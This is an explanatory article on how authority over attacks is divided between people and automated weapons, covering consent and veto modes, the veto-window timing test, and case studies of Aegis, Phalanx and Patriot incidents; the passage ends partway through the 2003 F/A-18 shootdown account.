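# Shared control of automated weapons: how authority to attack is divided between people and machines during a mission

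## What it means to divide authority over an attack

An automated weapon does part of the work of an attack itself, such as finding a target, following it, choosing when to fire or steering the warhead to it. An early example is the American Mk-24 torpedo, which first saw combat in May 1943. It detected the sound of German submarines with underwater microphones and steered towards it without further help from the aircrew. Most modern weapons fall somewhere between full human control and none, and the balance can change several times during a mission.

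Authority here means permission to decide or carry out a given step of an attack. A person can hold that permission, or designers and commanders can build it into a machine's settings. Legal responsibility is separate and stays with people, so if a ship's computer has permission to fire at an incoming missile, people still answer for what it hits.

### Steps, phases and who holds them

Officers call the steps leading to a strike the "kill chain" or the detect-to-engage sequence. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work traces how American engineers automated this sequence piece by piece. It can be simplified to seven steps: find an object, identify what it is, track it, select it as a target, release the weapon,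 stop the attack if something is wrong, and assess the result. Selecting a target and applying force to it are the critical functions, and most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns those two.

A mission also has phases: planning, launch, transit or search, attack, and then assessment or recovery. Each phase has its own tasks, but the same step can come up in more than one. For example, planners may select a class of target, such as missile launchers, before take-off, and a sensor may pick out a particular launcher hours later.

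Each combination of step and phase is a cell, which can be filled in four ways. The first two give authority over the step to a person or to the machine. In consent mode, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. In veto mode, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. Here is one way to fill the cells for an imaginary armed drone that searches an area while in radio contact with its operator.

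| Step | Planning and launch | Search | Attack | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person | Machine | – | – |
| Identify | Person | Consent | Machine | – |
| Track | – | Machine | Machine | – |
| Select | Person | Consent | – | – |
| Release | – | – | Veto | – |
| Stop | Person | Person | Person | – |
| Assess | – | – | – | Person |

Before launch, a planner draws the search area and lists the vehicles that count as targets. The software scans the area alone, but it needs the operator's approval before it treats an object as a target. After the operator approves, the software keeps the vehicle in view, checks that the vehicle is still the same one, and releases a missile after a short countdown unless the operator intervenes.

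If the radio fails or an enemy jams it, a condition known as lost link, nobody can consent to an attack or veto it. Either the attack lapses or the cells marked "Consent" and "Veto" change to "Machine", depending on what the designers decided long before the flight. In the second case, the aircraft can make attacks that a person could have blocked earlier in the same sortie.

The distinction between consent and veto comes from a scale for remotely operated undersea machines in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a simplified version, roughly as follows.

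| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
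| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If the supervisor is distracted, confused or asleep, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

### Sharing control and trading it

People and machines can divide a task by sharing control or by trading it, a distinction the engineering literature has made since Sheridan's work in the 1970s. They share control when both work on the same function at the same time, and they trade control when one of them has the whole function and hands it to the other.

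Control can be shared in several ways, which Inagaki illustrates mostly with examples from cars. Power steering extends the driver's strength. A lane-keeping system relieves the driver of some of the effort. When the driver steers and a computer holds the speed, each does a different part of the task. A weapon operator shares control of tracking by nudging a crosshair while software steadies the picture. If the operator then presses a key and the missile's own seeker takes over, control is traded rather than shared.

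Trading changes the division of authority over time. Inagaki's example is an airliner, which must be steered sideways (lateral navigation) and up and down (vertical navigation). Pilots usually do both at take-off. In the climb they may keep lateral navigation and give vertical navigation to the automation, in the cruise they often hand over both, and in the descent they may take one back. A designer who had to decide who does what once for the whole flight could automate neither function, only the lateral one, only the vertical one, or both, and none of these options is practical. Inagaki therefore insists on asking who does what and when, which also means asking what triggers a handover and who decides on it.

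### In, on and out of the loop

Generals, lawmakers and newspapers mostly use a smaller set of terms. Paul Scharre gives their usual meanings in Williams and Scharre's NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*. A human is "in the loop" if the machine performs a function for a time, then stops and waits for human input. A human is "on the loop" if the machine can continue by itself while someone monitors it and can intervene. A human is "out of the loop" if the machine performs the function and nobody can intervene.

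Each phrase applies to one function at one moment. The operator of the imaginary drone is in the loop for selection during the search, on the loop for release during the attack, and out of the loop for tracking throughout, so no single label describes the whole flight. Scharre similarly considers it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. His examples are a landmine and a toaster, which both work by a simple mechanical switch and leave humans out of the loop once somebody has set them.

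Even for a single function, whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on what the loop includes. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes switching the system on and steering, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. DiNapoli finds the same disagreement about weapons. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. The American jurist James Baker, who could be describing the same weapon, holds that a human is always in the loop somehow, because humans write the code and choose to deploy the machine.

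DiNapoli's more serious objection is that terms like "in the loop" set no standard for what the human must be able to do. The US Army's C-RAM gun system detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds, tracks them and shoots them down. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that the task begins to reach the limits of human reaction, according to a former operator DiNapoli quotes. Some critics say this operator is effectively out of the loop, despite being formally in it.

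DiNapoli would replace the loop entirely with "meaningful human control", a standard that many states and the Red Cross urge, though its meaning is disputed. That seems to go further than the argument requires, because he accepts that loops can describe isolated, well-defined decision cycles, and a single cell of the grid is one such cycle.

### Who chooses the mode

The grid shows who holds each step, but someone or something must also decide how to fill in the cells. Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, treat this decision as a second level of authority. Their model is general, although their project used a dozen small, unarmed surveillance helicopters to patrol a simulated airbase under one operator.

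At the lower level, each task has four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. The American fighter pilot John Boyd devised this sequence, known in the military as the OODA loop. Each stage of each task has one or more operating modes, and exactly one of them must be active at any time. At the "act" stage of landing a drone, for example, the operator may fly it down by remote control, the drone may land automatically with no way for the operator to intervene, or it may land automatically while the operator can still disconnect the autopilot. In a sample diagram, one task has one mode for observing, two each for orienting and deciding, and three for acting. If the modes can be chosen independently, that task alone has 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible configurations, and the system runs other tasks at the same time.

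The upper level, which can be called "mode authority", is the permission to choose among these configurations and so change who holds authority, for example by switching a weapon from manual to automatic. The choice determines the software's permission state, meaning the set of actions it may carry out at that moment without new human input. Saget and colleagues point out that the operator and the machine may prefer different modes, because each works from its own picture of the situation, the system and the operator's condition. For example, a tired operator may want to keep manual control when the software would take it away based on its estimate of workload.

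Confusion at this level can kill people even when every mode works as designed. On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* was steering in a backup mode that let other control stations take over unilaterally. Control moved by accident from the helm to a second station, the crew lost track of who had it, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker, killing ten sailors. DiNapoli recounts that the Navy first blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the bridge system's design had made their errors more likely.

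Inagaki doubts that mode authority should always rest with a person, and cites a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia. The pilots of a Boeing 757 reacted at once to a terrain alarm and applied full thrust, but they had left the speed brake extended from their earlier descent. He argues that automatically retracting the brake could have saved the aircraft, since nobody would want full thrust and the brake together. He thinks that general principles cannot settle who should have the final say, and that models and experiments are needed. An attack is a harder case, because at Cali the pilots' two intentions plainly contradicted each other and a machine would only have had to detect the contradiction.

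### Why the Defense Science Board gave up on levels

By the 2000s, parts of the US military were using Sheridan's ten-level scale to classify each vehicle and plan its move to higher levels. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed many of the studies that did this and recommended abandoning them. According to its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), planners had misread the levels as milestones for whole vehicles, when Sheridan had offered them as a vocabulary for describing the interaction between human and machine at a given time during a mission.

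The board's main argument is that a mission consists of many functions, some running one after another and some at once, and each may divide the work differently between human and computer. A system can therefore be at several levels simultaneously. In Williams and Scharre's volume, Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez apply the scale to each function in an aircraft's automatic navigation. Collecting position data is at level 10, with no human involvement. Choosing the correction to the flight path is at level 7, because displays keep the pilot informed. The system that warns of a collision and proposes a manoeuvre to avoid it is at level 4, because only the pilot can carry out the manoeuvre. The scale can therefore still be used to label individual functions, even though the aircraft as a whole has no single level.

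The board also made the practical objection that developers who aimed for particular levels of autonomy concentrated on the computer and neglected the people working with it, which led to brittle designs and a need for extra staff to fill the gaps.

The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine a system from three perspectives instead of using levels. One is the echelon, or rank in the chain of command: the pilot or sensor operator handles the vehicle, the section leader plans and replans the mission, and the commander considers the wider situation. Moving a function from a human to a computer at one echelon changes the coordination needed at the others. Another perspective is a set of five trade-offs, such as the one between following a plan efficiently and being able to notice that it is out of date.

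The third is the timeline, which matters most for weapons. The board divides a mission into initiation, implementation and termination. During initiation, software may help with route planning and take-off, and people may also specify the authority they will delegate and the limits on the machine's actions. During implementation, the vehicle follows its waypoints, while software can watch for failed actions or changes that make the plan obsolete. During termination, the vehicle may sort the collected data, fly home and land. The board expects humans and computers to exchange initiative and roles throughout the mission.

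The Pentagon had asked for ways to use autonomy more aggressively, so much of the framework concerns manpower and efficiency, and little of it concerns the decision to fire. A briefing by the same Defense Science Board task force, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012), lists "gaps between responsibility and authority" among the consequences of unmanned systems but does not develop the point. The board also maintained that humans supervise every system to some degree, which is hard to reconcile with the CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. According to CNAS, once a crew had anchored and activated the mine, it could detect a hostile submarine by sonar, classify it and release a torpedo without further human oversight. This counts as supervision only if the term includes limits that people set beforehand, and a term that broad does not distinguish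 a person who can stop an attack from one who cannot.

### The veto window

Time gives a sharper test. The veto window, *W*, runs from the first warning that a supervisor receives to the point after which nobody can stop the attack. Inside that window four things must happen. The supervisor has to notice the warning (*N*), judge whether the attack is wrong (*J*) and transmit an order (*S*, for sending), and the weapon has to abort (*A*). Supervision can work only if

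*W* ≥ *N* + *J* + *S* + *A*.

Suppose a drone announces its target and fires eight seconds later. The supervisor needs two seconds to notice and five to judge, the radio link takes one, and the weapon needs one more to stand down. Stopping the attack would take nine seconds, so the supervisor can't prevent it, despite being trained and having a stop button. Real margins can be about this tight. Inagaki notes that when an airliner's collision-avoidance system calls for a climb, pilots are supposed to begin it within five seconds. Those pilots are following a rehearsed instruction and don't have to work out whether a shape on a screen is a tank or a tractor.

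Several technical details change the sum. If the link is lost, *S* is infinite and no window is long enough. A slow downlink delays the warning and shortens *W*, as does software that filters alarms. Airliners, for example, hold back the fire bell during take-off until the aircraft has gained height or some seconds have passed. *J* grows with the number of warheads one person has to judge. The American CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser, releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles, and each one selects and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself within seconds. If one supervisor had to judge all 40 in turn, at even two seconds each, *J* would be 80 seconds. CNAS concludes that human control of each warhead would take 40 operators.

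If the operator does not respond in time, the weapon fires in veto mode but not in consent mode. Not firing may be harmless for a drone hunting trucks and fatal for a ship with a missile closing on it.

Supervision can pass the test and still be poor. A person may have a full minute but no useful information, or may approve every proposal on the screen. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom DiNapoli cites, asks that the person be trained, well informed and accountable, and have time to deliberate. The test covers only time, but the other conditions cannot help a person who has no time to deliberate.

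### Before, during, or not at all

When the window is too short for human judgement, people may have exercised that judgement earlier. Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine and legal scholar writing in Williams and Scharre's volume, places the last human decision at the moment after which people can no longer influence a weapon's direct violent effects. If operators can reprogram a cruise missile in flight, that moment comes when reprogramming stops being feasible. It comes at launch for a machine sent to find and attack tanks in a given area, even if the machine fires its first shot much later.

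The main arrangements differ in whether a person selected the specific target or group of targets, and whether a person can still stop the attack in time. With the CBU-105, an aircrew chose the column of vehicles, but nobody can recall the warheads. This arrangement is judgement before the attack, and US policy classes such weapons as semi-autonomous because its definition is based on who selected the targets. Under supervised autonomy, the machine selects and engages targets while a person watches and can stop it, provided the veto window is long enough. Under full autonomy, the machine selects and engages targets after activation, and no person watches or can intervene. The CAPTOR mine works this way. People chose where to lay the mine and what kind of sound would set it off, but they did not judge the particular submarine it would attack.

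Roorda and Work both think judgement before an attack can be enough. Roorda holds that the law requires an attack's effects to be lawful, whether a person or a machine makes the final distinctions, and that a careful commander can ensure this by choosing the weapon, place and time. CNAS adds that requiring supervision of every step might push commanders back to less precise, unguided bombs. Their case is persuasive for the CBU-105, because little on the ground can change in the seconds between the decision and its effect.

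It weakens as the gap grows, because uncertainty grows too. Roorda's own remedies for uncertainty include a smaller area, a shorter operation and less time between decision and effect. The Pentagon faced this problem with LOCAAS, a small missile for hunting mobile launchers that could fly out 70 miles and search an area of 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but defense officials declined to field it because they judged the risk of hitting something unintended too high, particularly if the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have raised the price and added new vulnerabilities.

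## Ship defences that can fire by themselves: Aegis and Phalanx

A warship's crew may have less than a minute to respond to an anti-ship missile, so they settle much of the response before any missile appears. Two US Navy systems, Aegis and Phalanx, can fire without further human input if the crew has authorised this. Aegis, in service since the 1980s, connects a powerful radar and computers to long-range missiles, and one Aegis ship can defend a whole group of ships. Phalanx, a gun with its own radar, fires at whatever gets past the defending missiles.

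### From manual to automatic

According to NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, Aegis compresses the steps of an engagement into seconds. The radar detects an object, and computers merge data from several sensors into one record, called a track. Operators choose a weapon, the software calculates when to launch it and where it will meet the target, and other radars guide the missile in.

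A person or the system must also identify the track. One aid is Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a coded radio challenge that transponders on friendly aircraft answer automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes four settings, which differ in how much of the identifying and firing people do.

| Setting | Who identifies the track | Who decides to fire |
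|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Person, from its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions | Person |
| Identification doctrines | Software, under rules the crew has switched on | Person |
| Auto SM (Standard Missile) | Software, which also picks out threats and alerts the crew | Person |
| Auto-Special | Software | Software, unless a person halts the engagement |

The crew can switch on three kinds of identification rule, separately or together. One sends an IFF challenge to anything in a given area. Another labels tracks as friend, unknown or hostile. A third, called Drop-Track, removes tracks that look like errors, such as those caused by weather, from the operator's display. A supervisor cannot then check whether a removed track was a real object.

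Firing works in consent mode at every setting up to Auto SM, and in veto mode at Auto-Special. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional training, semi-automatic firing in an air-defence system can suit aircraft in a crowded sky, where operators have a lot to sort out, while automatic firing can suit cruise missiles, which may give less warning.

The Army's Patriot system has nearly the same settings, but Kahn and colleagues find that the Navy relies more on human decisions. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can identify it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

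### Doctrine statements and the fire-inhibit switch

Commanders can give Aegis much more specific instructions than "manual" or "automatic". Operators control it with doctrine statements, which are rules that tie an automatic action to a set of conditions. A made-up example is "if a track is less than 30 km away, below 50 metres, faster than 250 metres per second and heading for the ship, and has not answered an IFF challenge, engage it with two missiles".

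The height limit excludes an airliner climbing away from an airport, and the speed limit excludes a fighter with a broken transponder that is slowing down to land. If the commander drops both limits because the enemy might attack at any height or speed, both aircraft could become targets.

The active statements make up the system's permission state. The ship's command holds mode authority, since it decides which statements to activate and when to cancel them. The Cove largely agrees with the jurist James Baker that a human stays in the loop whatever the mode. But an officer who activates a statement has judged only a kind of object, and may be asleep hours later when a particular object meets the conditions.

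Aegis ships also have a physical fire-inhibit switch in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. When set to inhibit, it blocks missile launches whatever mode the software is in, so it also guards against a badly written statement. However, it blocks launches needed to defend against a real missile as well as mistaken launches, and it cannot recall missiles the ship has already launched.

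### What Phalanx does once a crew enables it

*Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, describes Phalanx as essentially a stand-alone weapon with local and remote control panels. The crew can choose a manual or automatic mode against air targets.

In automatic mode, Phalanx's search radar sweeps the area around the ship, and the computer uses each object's speed and course to work out whether it is approaching and could hit the ship. If so, a second radar tracks it precisely. When the target comes within a couple of kilometres, the gun opens fire at several thousand rounds a minute. The tracking radar follows both the bullets and the target, and the computer corrects the aim so that the bullets hit. The gun stops when the object no longer counts as a threat, and the search resumes. In manual mode, the system does everything up to firing, then waits for an operator to press a button.

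In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023, Tom Watts notes that Phalanx can reportedly track six targets at once. It does not check identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. It classifies objects as hostile mainly by their motion, which works only while nothing harmless is moving in the same way. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses enemy radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*, without injuring anyone.

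Another layer of software can coordinate a ship's weapons. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, another Navy training text, describes a Ship Self-Defense System that combines data from the ship's sensors, ranks the threats, and either recommends how to engage them or, in automatic mode, engages them itself. Its automatic actions include jamming and launching decoys. Launching a decoy by mistake usually does far less harm than launching a missile by mistake, so a crew has reason to let the system launch decoys more readily than missiles.

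### The veto window at sea

Many anti-ship missiles fly just above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides them. A radar 10 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 3 metres when it is about 20 km away. The missile then arrives in 67 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or in 22 seconds at 900 metres per second.

The crew cannot use all of that time. As an illustration, suppose the ship has to destroy the missile at least 3 km away, so that Phalanx still has a chance if the interceptor misses. Suppose also that the interceptor takes 4 seconds to fly that far, and that Aegis takes 8 seconds to confirm the track and prepare a shot before it alerts the supervisor.

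| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first detection to impact | 67 | 22 |
| Last 3 km of the missile's flight | −10 | −3 |
| Interceptor's flight | −4 | −4 |
| Confirming the track and preparing the shot | −8 | −8 |
| Left for a person before launch | 45 | 7 |

The veto-window test here uses the same times as the earlier drone example: 2 seconds to notice, 5 to judge, 1 to send the order and 1 for the weapon to abort. Approving a shot takes 8 seconds, since the crew must notice, judge and send the order. They can easily do this against the slower missile, but a crew that insisted on consent against the faster one would launch too late.

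In veto mode the interceptor launches in time, but stopping it takes 9 seconds. If Aegis waits until the last useful moment to fire, and the supervisor can destroy the interceptor in flight, the supervisor has just enough time to veto, at 7 + 4 = 11 seconds. But a captain has little reason to let the software wait, because waiting uses up the whole safety margin. If Aegis fires as soon as the shot is ready, the interceptor reaches the faster missile in about 8 seconds, before the veto can stop it.

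Salvos leave less time for each decision. If four fast missiles arrive together and one supervisor has to judge each in turn, this takes 24 seconds, more than twice the best available window. Even if the missiles fly at 300 metres per second, one person could approve shots at eight at most. Phalanx has less time still. If it opens fire at 1.5 km, the slower missile is 5 seconds from impact and the faster one less than 2.

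Nobody can judge a target in that time, so the crew can only decide beforehand. Their last decision is to choose the conditions in a doctrine statement or to switch Phalanx to automatic.

### USS *Stark*, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the *Stark*, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The *Stark* had Phalanx but not Aegis. Its crew had been tracking the aircraft, but Phalanx was on standby and the ship did not fire.

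People held all the authority here, because the gun could do nothing until the crew enabled it. They did not do so in time, probably in part because Iraq was not an enemy of the United States. An Exocet flies at roughly 300 metres per second, which gave the crew more time than a supersonic missile would have, but only if they recognised the attack promptly.

Enabling Phalanx might not have been enough, because the ship's own structure blocked the gun from firing towards the missiles, and the crew did not turn the ship to give it a clear line of fire. The attack on the *Stark* therefore shows the danger of withholding permission, but it is weaker evidence that an automatic gun would have saved the ship.

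### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

The *Vincennes*, one of the first Aegis cruisers, was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988 when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The airliner was climbing in an approved civilian corridor. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian fighter and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

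Kahn and colleagues recount that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The crew were under extreme stress, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and the *Stark* disaster had happened little more than a year earlier. The Cove adds that operators labelled the airliner hostile by hand. Systems on other American ships had automatically labelled it friendly, but the ships had no single shared air picture and the information did not help the *Vincennes*.

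People therefore had the authority both to identify the aircraft and to fire. The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes, so they had far longer to decide than they would have had in a missile attack. They had enough time to veto the attack, but they misidentified the aircraft.

CNAS and The Cove both suggest that more automation might have prevented the shootdown. That is plausible for identification, since the automatic label on the other ships was right. But that does not mean the crew should have let Aegis fire automatically, because the result would have depended on the conditions in the doctrine statement. Better displays might also have helped. Kahn and colleagues note that later Navy research identified as factors the design of the Aegis interface and people's tendency to favour information that confirms what they already believe.

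### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* was defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthi movement in Yemen. The cruiser fired at two American F/A-18 fighters that were coming in to land on the carrier. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

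The Navy released the investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions. Published accounts do not specify which mode Aegis was in, but investigators criticised the captain's decision to engage, which suggests that a person, rather than the Auto-Special mode, fired the missiles.

Identification problems began before the captain made any decision. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes intermittent IFF failures and repeated losses of Link 16, the data link that shares the positions of friendly forces. The crew had also reduced radar coverage for a helicopter landing and restored it shortly before the ship fired. The shift changed while the fighters were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. They saw the jets as unknown contacts, which the crew then mistook for anti-ship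 missiles.

Missing information counted against the jets. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that ships under this kind of attack must shoot down anything they cannot positively identify as friendly. Kahn and colleagues quote a similar rule from a 1991 Navy training manual. The manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, but instructs sailors to assume an enemy if they get no correct reply and time is short.

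Eyer also writes that Aegis automatically sends an IFF challenge before a launch and will not fire at an aircraft that returns the right military code, which gives the machine a veto. He wrote this before the Navy released its findings, and the later press accounts do not mention the safeguard. If he is right, the safeguard depended on the same equipment that was failing that night.

The investigators believed the captain still had enough information to avoid the mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that the crew relied too heavily on information from the ship's technology.

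Officers on the carrier could have overruled him. Eyer explains that the strike group's commander, or the battle watch captain acting for him, exercises "command by negation", a form of veto mode between people in which subordinates go ahead unless a superior forbids it. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a supposed enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

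The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. An order at 11:30 could not have affected either, but an immediate one might have prevented the second launch, because the second jet's crew saw the first explosion before the second missile left the ship. The choice of order also mattered, because under US air-defence doctrine "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" also calls for their destruction. The first jet's crew perhaps had the best view of what was happening, but they had no authority over it and ejected after watching the missile turn towards them.

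U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to too little joint training, weak cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning sailors did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. However, Navy officers told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and that the service had since spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis deficiencies.

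*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American policy group ARI, argues that design largely sets the conditions for human oversight before a weapon enters service. The *Gettysburg* case partly supports this, since operators could not allow for a fault they did not know about. But the investigators also found that the crew missed other signs that the jets were friendly. Telling crews in general to trust the machine more would have helped on the *Vincennes*, where the crew misread good data, but done harm on the *Gettysburg*, where the crew trusted bad data.

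### The argument from defensive systems

Supporters of wider delegation often cite weapons like these. Watts quotes the US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which argued in 2020 that states had used weapons with autonomous functions for decades. CNAS claims that American weapons with such functions have proved effective, reliable and safe in combat, and that the military has pursued fully autonomous engagement only in "rigidly prescribed situations". It adds that people make many of the mistakes. In one analysis of the war in Afghanistan, misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and human operators made most of those errors.

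The comparison with human error is fair, and the *Vincennes* case supports it. The long safety record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ship can carry Aegis for decades while its crew approves every shot. Such a record is little evidence of how well the software would choose targets alone. Watts warns that outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. Without that information, nobody outside the military can count how often automatic firing succeeded or failed.

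Watts writes that as air-defence operators changed from active controllers into passive supervisors, some appear to have lost their understanding of the situation and of how the system was choosing targets. He argues that the use of these weapons has already shaped what militaries consider an appropriate level of human control. On this view, decades of practice are not evidence that the supervision works, because people may have grown used to weak supervision.

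Critics can also reply that ship defences perform an unusually easy task. They defend a known point, so software can measure whether something is heading towards it. Crews can enable automatic fire for a short period, while their assessment of the surrounding traffic is still current. The targets are mostly missiles and drones with nobody on board, so many mistakes waste only ammunition. US policy reflects some of these differences by exempting certain supervised defensive systems from a special senior review.

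The reply fits Phalanx better than Aegis. Phalanx fires only at close range, though the *Jarrett* still hit another ship with it. Aegis missiles travel far into airspace shared with fighters and airliners, and on the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* the supposed threat was an aircraft with people aboard. CNAS itself stresses that being able to return Aegis quickly to human control matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. The case for delegation is weaker still for a drone that searches for vehicles to attack, because it has no fixed point to defend and the vehicles usually have people in them.

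## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American missile system that defends troops and bases on land against aircraft and missiles. Like the ship defences, it classifies objects largely by how they move. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft that the software had classified as incoming missiles, killing three airmen. Both times, the soldiers at the controls had the authority to stop the attack.

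A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers watch radar screens. A command post at the battalion, the next level up, coordinates several batteries.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot system, describes two operating modes: semi-automatic, in which the operator must consent to an attack, and automatic, in which the operator can veto one. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

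Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to direct each step of the response. According to Hawley, the Army was overconfident in the automatic mode after the war, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

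The Army also had reason to fear failing to intercept a missile. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a software timing error prevented a Patriot battery from intercepting it.

### The Tornado, 23 March

By 2003 Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. A battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a British board of inquiry found about the first shootdown.

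At 2:48 a.m. local time, two Tornado bombers were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew, on watch for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

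The system had weak evidence for displaying the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The software's criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and were so broad that a descending bomber met them. The board thought that programmers should have narrowed the criteria to the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado did not answer the IFF challenge because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted challenges but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted type that all coalition aircraft used.

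The crew also could not easily check with anyone else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew were cut off from the wider air picture, not that the weapon fired by itself.

The firing mode that night is uncertain. The board writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests consent mode. However, the Defense Science Board (2005), reviewing Patriot's performance in the war, describes crews' operation of the system as largely automatic. The crew may have approved the shot or merely failed to veto it.

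In either case, the crew had more time than many ship crews facing a missile. A minute is several times the nine seconds that a veto took in the earlier examples. The British board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed their radar.

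US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and nobody faced charges or discipline. The British board agreed that the crew had complied, but it listed the rules among the causes because they did too little to prevent an attack on a misclassified friendly aircraft.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

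After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Some units left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone made the launchers ready again.

No second-by-second record of the next shootdown exists. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working. Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had lived with the battalion before the invasion, pieced together the events from unnamed Army sources. Central Command published its own summary that December, which The Washington Post described in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The following sequence comes from these two accounts and Hawley's.

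1. Two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. A Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi ballistic missile and told the battalion command post, which also labelled it a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the same supposed missile. Its screens showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself.
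3. The matching reports made the soldiers at all three places more confident that the missile was real.
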